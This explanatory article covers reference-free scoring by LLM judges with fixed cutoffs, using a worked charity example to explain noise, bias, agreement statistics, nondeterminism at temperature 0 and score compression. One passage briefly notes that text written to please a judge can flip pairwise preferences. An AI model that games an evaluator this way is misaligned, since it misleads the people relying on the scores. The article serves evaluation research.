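# Selecting AI outputs by judge-model score and a fixed cutoff when there is no reference answer

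## What a judge score is and what a cutoff does with it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can grade text as well as write it. A developer supplies a piece of text and some criteria, and the model returns a number. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, or simply a judge. The term also covers the model's version, the prompt, the rubric (the written criteria) and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words, because changing any of these can shift the scores. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a feature that steers the feed on Meta's Threads, defines a judge in nearly the same way. It adds that good agreement with people does not by itself calibrate a numeric score or a new threshold.

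Scoring is reference-free when the judge has no correct or example answer to compare the text with. Many developers then use a program that keeps every output scoring at or above a fixed number, the cutoff, and discards the rest.

### One pipeline from end to end

Suppose an advice charity wants to publish replies to 200 common questions from tenants. A model drafts five replies to each question, 1,000 in all. For each reply, a program sends the judge a prompt containing the question, the reply and a rubric, and asks for a whole number from 1 to 10. The judge writes a short explanation and then the rating, in a fixed format so the program can find it. Replies that score 8 or more go on the website, and nobody reads the others.

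What an 8 means depends on the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for this kind of grading. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria for a rating from 1 to 10, but it doesn't define the difference between a 7 and an 8.

The true quality of a reply is the score it would get by the charity's own standard, which in practice might be the average rating of several experienced housing advisers. The quality bar is the true quality a reply needs to be acceptable. The cutoff applies to the judge's scores, so the bar and the cutoff can pick out different replies even if both are 8.

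Developers use cutoffs for several jobs:

- They filter training data, as in *LegalOne* and *FineInstructions*: *LegalOne* (2026) dropped any sample with an overall score or subscore below 7 out of 10, and *FineInstructions* (2026) kept pairs scoring at least 4 out of 5.
- They check a system before release: the documentation from Microsoft for its rubric evaluators lets a developer set a pass threshold anywhere from 0.0 to 1.0.
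- They flag harmful conduct: Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, an Anthropic tool for measuring how often a model misbehaves, count a transcript as showing the behaviour when it scores 7 or more out of 10.
- They choose among candidate answers, a task for which Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, study single-response scores, and a program can stop at the first candidate that clears the cutoff.

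The choice of cutoff often has little justification behind it. In one offline evaluation, Wang and colleagues counted items scoring at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They state that 0.8 was an existing internal quality bar, not chosen from human labels, and that the production system did not use it to admit items.

### Why there is no answer key

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check the tenants' replies in a comparable way, since two good ones may share hardly a sentence. The same is true of a travel post about Hawaii, one of the tasks Zheng and colleagues set. A research idea's value may be unknown until somebody has done the research. A model's conduct is harder still to check, and Gupta and colleagues note that researchers generally do not know how common a given behaviour is in the model under test.

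Older automatic measures got round this by comparing an output with a reference text that a person had written. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping runs of words. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tested such measures against human ratings of news summaries. One version of ROUGE reached an average rank correlation of 0.165, where 1 would mean that it put the summaries in the same order as the human raters. Their own method had GPT-4 write evaluation steps from a short description of the task and criteria, then follow them to give a score from 1 to 5. It reached 0.514 without a reference text. They also noticed that one digit tended to dominate the scores.

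Zheng and colleagues named the approach "LLM-as-a-judge" in the same year. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeller 85% of the time, and two human labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

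Both results measure only how well a judge puts outputs in order. If a judge scored every output two points lower, its rank correlation and its record of picking the better answer would stay the same, but a cutoff of 8 would reject almost everything. The founding studies therefore give good reason to use a judge to compare outputs, but much weaker reason to treat an 8 as "acceptable". Gupta and colleagues, who do rely on a cutoff, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and checked whether the judge placed each one in the same low, medium or high band as a person did. Agreement was best at the two ends of the scale.

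### Scoring one output or comparing two

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output and gives it a score. In pairwise judging, it sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues expected pointwise scores to miss small differences between outputs and to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging is harder to scale, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs. Five replies to one tenant's question make 10 pairs, and all 1,000 replies would make 499,500.

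*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) has the most detailed evidence that comparing answers is steadier than scoring them one at a time. The study analyzed the sources of variation in 350,000 judgments, and it measured whole chat systems rather than single answers. With pointwise scoring by one judge, adding test questions could not raise reliability above a ceiling, because judges disagreed about which systems were better. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling was 0.60 across a pool of nine judges and just under 0.80 across the six current models among them. Pairwise judging raised it to 0.986 but introduced a new error, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

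By contrast, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding irrelevant features the judge favoured flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. Pairwise judging may well be steadier than absolute scoring unless someone is writing to please the judge, in which case it may well be easier to exploit.

A cutoff requires a measure of how good each reply is, and pairwise results only rank replies against each other. The best of five bad replies still wins its comparisons, but the charity has to know whether a reply is fit to publish. Pipelines with a fixed cutoff therefore nearly always score replies pointwise, and they take on the weaknesses of pointwise scores.

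### What goes into a score

A judge's score for one output on one run is the sum of four parts:

*x* = *q* + *s* + *d* + *e*

The observed score is *x*, and the output's true quality is *q*. Severity, *s*, is the average difference between the judge's scores and the human standard, negative for a harsh judge and positive for a generous one. The term *d* is this judge's error on this particular output, such as a preference for bullet points that raises one reply's score and not another's. Repeat noise, *e*, is the part of the score that changes when the same judge scores the same output again under the same settings.

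Suppose a reply about deposits has a true quality of 7.0. The judge scores replies 0.5 too high overall, overrates this one by a further 0.7, and on this run has an error *e* of −0.1. The score is 8.1 and the reply goes online. If the charity averages many runs of the judge, *e* shrinks towards zero and the score settles at 8.2, which is very stable but 1.2 points too high.

Averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance of *e* (its average squared distance from the mean) by *n* and leaves *s* and *d* unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of twelve judges on student essays, Sunkavalli (2026) likewise found that repeated calls made scores more stable but not more accurate.

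Judges can differ in severity by enough to decide whether an answer passes the cutoff. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and score one another's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers averaged 7.91 with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.62 with Gemini 3 Flash, which puts the two averages on opposite sides of a cutoff of 8. Comparing judges shows only how they differ from one another. If all five were too generous by the same amount, only human ratings would reveal it.

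The term *d* is harder to detect because it stays the same from run to run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated ratings of 120 requests written by learners of English, using three models, four prompt wordings and five runs of each combination. Runs of the same model and prompt wording agreed closely, at .91 to .94. But dependability, a form of reliability that suits cutoffs because it treats differences between models and prompts as error, was .67 for one call and only .71 for the average of five calls. Kishore chose the variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real judges.

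All three models in the simulation also shared a fault. They rewarded length, which the human raters did not, and neither the reliability figures nor the usual agreement statistics revealed this. A pipeline that scores each output only once is worse still because, as Anand points out, a single run cannot distinguish *d* from *e*.

### What the cutoff does to 1,000 replies

Suppose the true quality of the charity's replies averages 7, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1. The judge has no severity at all. Its reply-specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 and its repeat noise one of 0.8. Quality and errors follow independent bell curves, and bar and cutoff are both 8. Setting aside for now the rounding to whole numbers and the ends of the scale, these are the counts to expect:

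| | Judge score 8 or more (published) | Judge score below 8 (discarded) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True quality 8 or more** | 108 | 51 (false rejects) | 159 |
| **True quality below 8** | 132 (false accepts) | 709 | 841 |
| **Total** | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A false accept is a selected output that falls below the quality bar. A false reject is a discarded output that meets it. Precision is the share of selected outputs that meet the bar, here 108 out of 240, or 45%. Recall is the share of outputs meeting the bar that the program selects, here 108 out of 159, or 68%. So more than half of the replies the charity publishes fall below its bar, even though the judge is unbiased and the cutoff is set exactly at the bar. The judge's decisions are still right 82% of the time, mostly because the program correctly discards 709 replies that fall below the bar.

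The judge lets through 16% of the substandard replies (132 of 841), which is easy to confuse with the share of published replies that are substandard, 55% (132 of 240). That share depends heavily on how many good replies there were to begin with. A judge can also make one kind of error far more often than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of required points. The model accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present.

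Which of the two measures matters more depends on the use. Wang and colleagues put precision first because an irrelevant item that gets into a feed can lead to repeated unwanted posts, whereas wrongly rejecting a relevant item mainly reduces coverage. Human raters confirmed 94.4% of a sample of about 90 items that their judge had labelled relevant.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 as 70% real differences in quality and 30% measurement error. For the charity, the variances are 1 for true quality, 0.36 for *d* and 0.64 for *e*, so reliability is 1 out of 2, or 0.5. Someone who only compared repeated runs would count *d* as real, because *d* stays the same between runs, and would report 0.68. Similarly, *The Coin Flip Judge?*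 (2026) attributes 55.3% of the variance in two small OpenAI models' scores to differences between questions and 44.7% to noise within them. The 55.3% includes the judges' stable errors, so the share due to true quality is probably smaller.

Reliability also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. If the charity's replies differed half as much, the same judge making the same errors would have a reliability of 0.2. Zhu shows the same effect in a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the variation among the answers changed.

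Calibration is agreement between a score and what people take it to mean. If users read the score as a human rating, replies scoring 8 should average 8 from the housing advisers. If they read 0.8 as the probability that an output is acceptable, 80% of the outputs with that score should be acceptable. The charity's judge is miscalibrated when its scores are read as human ratings, even though its severity is zero. Half the variance in its scores is error, so replies that score 8, one point above the average of 7, have an average true quality of only 7.5.

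## Measuring how much a score changes on repetition

Repeat noise is the easiest part of a judge's error to measure because it takes no human ratings. The charity only has to send the same replies to its judge several times and compare the scores each reply gets.

### Running the test

The replies should come from the real task, since a judge's scores can vary little on one kind of text and a lot on another. The charity might draw 100 of its 1,000 replies at random and score each ten times, with the model version, prompt, rubric and sampling settings it will use in production. The main sampling setting is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the judge's output more random.

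Caching and unreadable responses can both spoil the test. Software that caches stores a model's response and returns the copy when the same request comes in again. This would make any judge look perfectly steady, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, turned caching off for their repeat runs. The charity should also count the responses its program can't read. When Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested five commercial models, some responses departed from the required format, and the parsing errors led to wrong or invalid scores.

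Three of the charity's replies might come back like this:

| Reply about | Ten scores | Standard deviation | Runs matching the most common score | Runs scoring 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 9 nine times, 10 once | 0.32 | 90% | 10 of 10 |
| Repairs | 8 seven times, 7 three times | 0.48 | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| Eviction | 4 once, 5 three times, 6 four times, 7 twice | 0.95 | 40% | 0 of 10 |

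The eviction reply's scores vary the most, but the program would discard it every time. The repairs reply's scores differ by only one point, yet whether it goes online depends on the run. It is not unusual for the most common score to appear in only 70% of runs. Even the most consistent judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested gave their most common score in only 70 to 80% of runs.

To get one standard deviation for the whole set, the charity should average the squared standard deviations and take the square root. Averaging the standard deviations themselves understates the noise when a few replies are much noisier than the rest.

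The share of replies that pass on some runs and fail on others grows as the charity adds runs, so it can't be compared between a test with three runs and a test with ten. The chance that two runs disagree about a reply doesn't grow in this way. For the repairs reply, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 47%, and the charity can average this figure over all the replies.

Under the earlier assumptions, where the charity's judge has repeat noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, two runs would give different verdicts on about 200 of the 1,000 replies. The charity would publish about 240 replies based on either run, and about 100 of those would fail on the other run.

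The number of replies matters more than the number of runs per reply, at least when estimating the noise across the whole set. If the noise is normally distributed, five runs leave the standard deviation for one reply uncertain by about 35%. Pooling 100 replies, each scored five times, reduces the uncertainty to about 3.5%.

A steady average score is no substitute for this test, because individual scores can still change. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 instances per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, averages over 9,045 samples moved by at most 0.0017 between five runs, yet 10 to 14% of the samples did not get the same score every time. That is acceptable for a benchmark,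 because the changes cancel out in the average, but a cutoff applies to each output separately.

### Agreement statistics

Researchers usually summarize repeated scores with one coefficient. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two runs match, but it is misleading when one score dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

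Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same output. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if the runs always agree, and 0 if two scores of the same output are no closer than scores of different outputs. By convention, 0.8 counts as good agreement. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as a disagreement of 1. For numbers, the disagreement can be the squared gap between the scores, and for ordered categories, it can be larger for distant scores than for neighbouring ones.

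The charity's two runs agree on 80% of their verdicts. But each run rejects 76% of the replies, so two unrelated runs with the same rejection rate would agree 64% of the time. Observed disagreement is 0.20 and chance disagreement is 0.36, which gives an alpha of about 0.45.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in repeated scores that comes from differences between outputs. For the charity it is 0.68, the figure given earlier for someone who only compares repeated runs. Alpha is also 0.68 when calculated on the scores with squared differences. The same judge therefore has 80% raw agreement, an alpha of 0.45 on verdicts and an ICC of 0.68 on scores, so a reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know which it is.

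The ICC has several versions. ICC(2,1) counts a uniform shift between runs as error, such as every score in one run being half a point higher than in another. ICC(3,1) ignores such a shift, so it is better suited to ranking outputs than to applying a cutoff. ICC(3,*k*) measures the reliability of the average of *k* runs. It is higher than the single-run figure, so it is misleading if the pipeline will score each output only once.

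Scores can change between runs even when the ICC is very high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models each scored 996 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. The GPT model's ICC(3,1) was .935, but its runs gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. The average difference was 0.24 points, which is small compared with the differences between answers but large enough to change whether an answer near the cutoff passes.

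### Noise when a judge scores one output

*Rating Roulette* is the best-known study of how consistent judges are across repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B) three times on the same material with the same prompts and settings. On SummaC, a collection of news summaries, the judges classified each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen, all below 0.8. Adding more runs did not significantly change these values.

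The researchers also had the judges rate summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. When DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their ratings, the scores changed little for coherence and factual consistency but a great deal for fluency. A single repeatability figure for each judge would not show this difference, so a pipeline that applies a separate cutoff to each criterion needs to test the repeatability of each one.

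In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, which has many more repeats per answer, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10 at temperature 1. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.60 points within a question, so the 95% margin of error for one score is about 1.2 points either way. The ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77. However, both sets of answers averaged above 9, and that similarity alone lowers the ICC. The noise could also differ for weaker answers.

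Lau's study is closer to a working pipeline because it used real questions and answers from a company's chatbot, which looks up internal documents before replying. She had two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5), two GPT models (GPT-4o and its mini version) and Gemini 2.5 Flash score each answer from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Completeness scores varied the most. Lowering the temperature clearly reduced variation in the two GPT models' scores and almost eliminated it in Gemini's. It made little difference for the Claude models overall, and Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 1. Nobody else can repeat the test because the answers contain the company's private information.

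Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared much more consistent in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), where it rated how aligned or misaligned models' answers were. At temperature 0, it gave 94% of the answers the same score on all three runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.09. The rating scales and prompts also differed, so it's unclear how much of the contrast comes from the criterion. The charity couldn't use either result as a substitute for its own test.

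Scores also tend to vary mainly on a minority of outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs three times each and gave 69% of them the same score every time, but the largest gap between an output's highest and lowest scores was 25 points. In Lau's study, Gemini at temperature 1 gave most questions a steady accuracy score but gave a few sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. An average standard deviation makes such a judge look mildly noisy on everything. The charity should therefore look at the noisiest replies individually, since the same fixable fault in the rubric may affect them all.

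### Noise when a judge compares two outputs

Haldar and Hockenmaier found still less agreement when the same three models compared pairs of conversations from MT-Bench. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama, 0.51 for DeepSeek and 0.56 for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs.

In the pairwise part of *The Coin Flip Judge?*, each of two judges compared the two answers to each question 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of trials that depart from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% across the judges but differed between easy and hard questions. The judges' median flip rates were only 4% and 6%, while 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

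A flip rate can understate the chance that a second run will change the result. If a judge picks one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The study's 13.6% also reflects any effect of answer order, as well as repeat noise, because the program shuffled the two answers between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a high flip rate even with no randomness.

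None of these rates can be used to estimate how often verdicts would change at a fixed cutoff. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A small random change in judgment can reverse a choice between two nearly equal answers, but a change of the same size in a score alters a verdict only when the score is near the cutoff. The rates are also consistent with Anand's finding that pairwise judging ranks chat systems more reliably, because a system's rank depends on many comparisons and much of the noise in single verdicts averages out.

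### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

Even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable next word, the same request often produces different responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, temperature 0 cut the pairwise flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The likely cause is that a provider's servers process requests from many users together, in batches. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up the long sums inside the model, and because computers round after each step, the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

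Rounding differences in a language model are tiny, and the most probable word usually stays the same. But if "7" and "8" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the judge outputs. It can also change a word early in the judge's explanation, after which the rest of the explanation may differ and lead to a different score.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that a user who submits the same prompt repeatedly can get different outputs, depending on which other requests share the batch. An analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all LLM services give inconsistent results. Engineers can prevent this inconsistency with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch.

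Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a judge as a scientific instrument. Before collecting any data, they set how stable it had to be, and it twice failed to meet that standard. In the first campaign, a model at temperature 0 read partial solutions to arithmetic problems and gave the probability that each would turn out correct. When the judging was repeated, the median change in probability was 0.0067, well within the limit of 0.03. But the rankings of the four candidate solutions to each problem had a median correlation of 0.40 between repeats, below the required 0.90. Many candidates had almost identical probabilities, so small amounts of noise changed their order.

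The stability of the probabilities matters more for a cutoff. Only 5% of them shifted by more than 0.08, so few verdicts would change unless many candidates were close to the cutoff.

In the second campaign, a judge ranked ten solutions at a time. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. They required 99 identical rankings and got 78. The top choice matched in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. In later tests, 80.5% of repeated rankings were identical within a day and 80.0% across days, so an overnight change to the model doesn't explain the differences. Services from four providers had median rates of identical rankings between 74% and 88%. OpenAI's responses carry a "fingerprint" that identifies the system that produced them, but responses with the same fingerprint agreed no better than the others.

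Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model with batch-invariant kernels on their own server. Between runs, 1.3% of the rankings differed when the server was quiet and 10.8% differed when it was handling eight other streams of requests. Load can therefore produce about as much disagreement as they saw on the commercial services, but they do not claim it was the cause there because they could not observe the load on those services. These percentages are for rankings of arithmetic, where one swap among ten candidates counts as a failure. Scores from 1 to 10 should change less easily.

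The charity should therefore spread its repeat runs over busy and quiet hours, and measure how consistent the judge is before requiring a particular level of agreement. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their requests would have shown that they could not reach either of their targets.

Removing the randomness might also make the judge slightly worse. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' SummaC labels with human labels, using balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent summaries equal weight:

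| Judge | One run with sampling (average) | Sampling turned off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

They conclude that turning sampling off (temperature 0) hurts performance. But the loss relative to a single sampled run is 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs for any of the three judges. The loss relative to the majority vote is clearer, at 1.4 to 3.0 points, but the vote takes three times as many calls. A pipeline limited to one call per output loses very little by using temperature 0.

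Some developers instead fix the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of chance choices. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, point out that this makes one draw repeatable but doesn't make it typical. They had three judges pick the best of five answers 100 times, changing only the seed, and the agreement among the judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.000. A fixed seed would have shown them only one value from that range.

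### A steady judge can still be wrong

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. In the terms used earlier, the repeat test measures *e* but not the judge's severity or its stable error on each output.

Norman and colleagues have the largest body of evidence, all of it from pairwise comparisons. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models at temperature 0 and repeated part of the test with 16 of them. A steady judge could be good or bad. Qwen 3 8B was the steadiest, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. Its share of wins for the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. It also ranked third from the bottom in agreement with the labels on JudgeBench, which mark objectively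 correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a reliability of 0.977 and was among the best judges on every benchmark.

When comparing a judge with people, Norman and colleagues correct for chance agreement using Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance can't fully explain this gap, although the researchers attribute it to chance. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them. Before comparing the two figures, it helps to check that they cover the same items.

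For pointwise scores, the closest equivalent is the study based on item response theory, a set of statistical models that exam designers use to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the "ability" is an output's quality, θ, and the chance that it scores at least *k* is:

*P*(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

In this formula, α is a slope (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) that shows how sharply the judge separates better from worse outputs, and βₖ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring *k* or more. Seven models rated texts and images at temperature 0, each using four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. This tests how small changes to the prompt affect the score, rather than how much the score varies when the same prompt is repeated.

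*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* sets two requirements for a consistent judge. The spread of quality among outputs with the same score should vary by no more than 10% between prompts, and reliability should be at least 0.7. No model met both on every criterion. More detailed instructions often helped, but not always. For dialogue naturalness, GPT-4o's variation between prompts fell from 28% to 10% with a more detailed prompt, and to 1% when the judge also reasoned step by step. With the same two changes, GPT-4o-mini's variation rose from 11% to 21% and then to 47%.

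Meeting both requirements did not guarantee agreement with people. GPT-4o easily met both when rating the factual consistency of summaries, with 5% variation and a reliability of 0.91, but the difference in estimated quality between its highest-rated and lowest-rated summaries was 1.89 times the difference for human raters. The method estimates θ from the judge's own scores, so high reliability shows only that the judge applies a standard consistently, but people may use a different standard. The image ratings are the clearest example, with reliability from 0.80 to 0.96 but almost no correlation with human ratings.

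## Reading the histogram and spreading out bunched scores

The charity can draw a histogram, a bar chart of how many replies received each score, to see how many are close enough to the cutoff that scoring them again could change whether they pass.

### Plotting the scores

The earlier table of 1,000 replies assumed that scores follow a smooth bell curve. Judges that give whole numbers often produce something much lumpier. Suppose the charity's scores come back like this:

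| Score | Replies | Share published if this is the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 28 | 3% |
| 8 | 140 | 17% |
| 7 | 610 | 78% |
| 6 | 130 | 91% |
| 5 | 55 | 96.5% |
| 4 | 25 | 99% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% |

A cutoff of 7 publishes 780 replies, and a cutoff of 8 publishes 170. No cutoff gives a number in between, since 7.5 selects the same 170 replies as 8. If the charity wanted the best 400, it would have no basis for choosing the other 230 from the 610 replies that scored 7. Noise also matters more when so many replies share a score. With the cutoff at 8, the charity would publish 61 more replies if a new run raised one in ten of the 7s to an 8.

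Four features are worth looking for:

- Few occupied values: here 88% of the scores are 6, 7 or 8, so the ten-point scale works more like a three-point one.
- A pile at the cutoff or just below it: a small change in the judge or the cutoff then changes the verdict on a large share of the outputs.
- A ceiling, where many outputs get the highest score: no cutoff can separate them.
- Two humps: these may be good and bad outputs with a convenient gap between them, but they may also be two different tasks.

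The charity should therefore draw a separate histogram for each kind of question. If replies about deposits bunch at 8 and replies about eviction bunch at 6, a cutoff of 7 mostly sorts the replies by topic. A judge can also be stricter on some topics than others. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6. The typical model scored essays about driverless cars 0.25 points lower than the human raters did, and essays about car-free cities 0.12 points higher.

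### What a histogram can't show

The pile at 7 might mean that most replies are about equally good, or that the judge gives a 7 to replies of very different quality. The histogram would look the same in both cases.

Scores bunched at the maximum are just as ambiguous. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored its own responses to 2,284 tasks from 0 to 5 and gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. Those scores may be inflated, but more than half of the tasks were maths, science or coding problems with checkable answers, and GPT-5-mini may have solved most of them.

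Running a second judge on the same outputs can expose a scoring problem, even without human labels. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, a 2026 study of research-level maths, two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 judges scored the same solutions mostly near 10. The difference must come from the judges, but the histograms don't show which are more accurate. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares judges' ratings with workers' ratings, a Llama judge gave nearly constant scores, so almost any cutoff would pass nearly everything or nearly nothing.

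If the charity has human scores for a sample, it can divide the standard deviation of the judge's scores by that of the human scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares the two standard deviations to detect compression. Repeat noise spreads out a judge's scores, so a ratio well below 1 is a strong sign of compression. The average error can be near zero even when the scores are compressed. Kimi-K2.6, one of the models that Rangel and Davalos tested, scored only 0.01 points too low on average but compressed its scores like the rest. The charity can also plot the judge's average score at each human score, although regression to the mean can flatten this chart even when the judge uses the full scale.

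### Scores crowded near the top

Girrbach and colleagues studied this pattern using 5,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. Twelve judges scored every response from 1 to 10 without a reference answer. The preferred responses often averaged above 8, and the rejected ones averaged only slightly less. Even the rejected responses averaged between 7 and 8 when Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1 scored them.

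Judge models often gave both responses in a pair the same score. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. For InternLM2.5 20B, 69% of pairs were ties. A program choosing the best answer would have to break these ties arbitrarily, and no cutoff could separate the tied responses.

The researchers suggest that most responses seem strong when the judge sees them alone. Some high scores may be deserved, since a response can lose a comparison and still be good. People also rate chatbot answers above the middle of the scale, with human ratings averaging 3.49 and 3.81 out of 5 in two of the study's other datasets. The small gap between preferred and rejected responses is therefore better evidence of a problem than the high averages are.

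### Scores drawn to the middle

Judges of essays and medical drawings tend to give too few scores at both ends of the scale. Researchers who study human raters call this central tendency.

Among the essay scores that Rangel and Davalos collected, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. The typical model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. Only ten essays had a human score of 6, but the typical model gave a 5 or 6 to only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, so a school using a cutoff of 5 would miss nearly all of its best essays.

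Some of this may be a disagreement about length. Essay length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, but 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Rangel and Davalos acknowledge that the models may be following the rubric more closely than the human raters did.

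The medical evidence comes from the Clock Drawing Test, in which patients draw a clock face as part of screening for cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models score 597 drawings from 0 to 5. They chose about 100 drawings at each score, so the mix of drawings could not explain a shortage of 0s and 5s in the models' scores. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have had a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have had a 5. Yet 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, so that figure alone would hide the problem.

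Errors at the ends of a scale can only go inwards, so any imperfect judge will show some of this effect. A fairer test compares GPT-5 with an image model the researchers trained on human-scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings, moderately more than the trained model's 25.6%.

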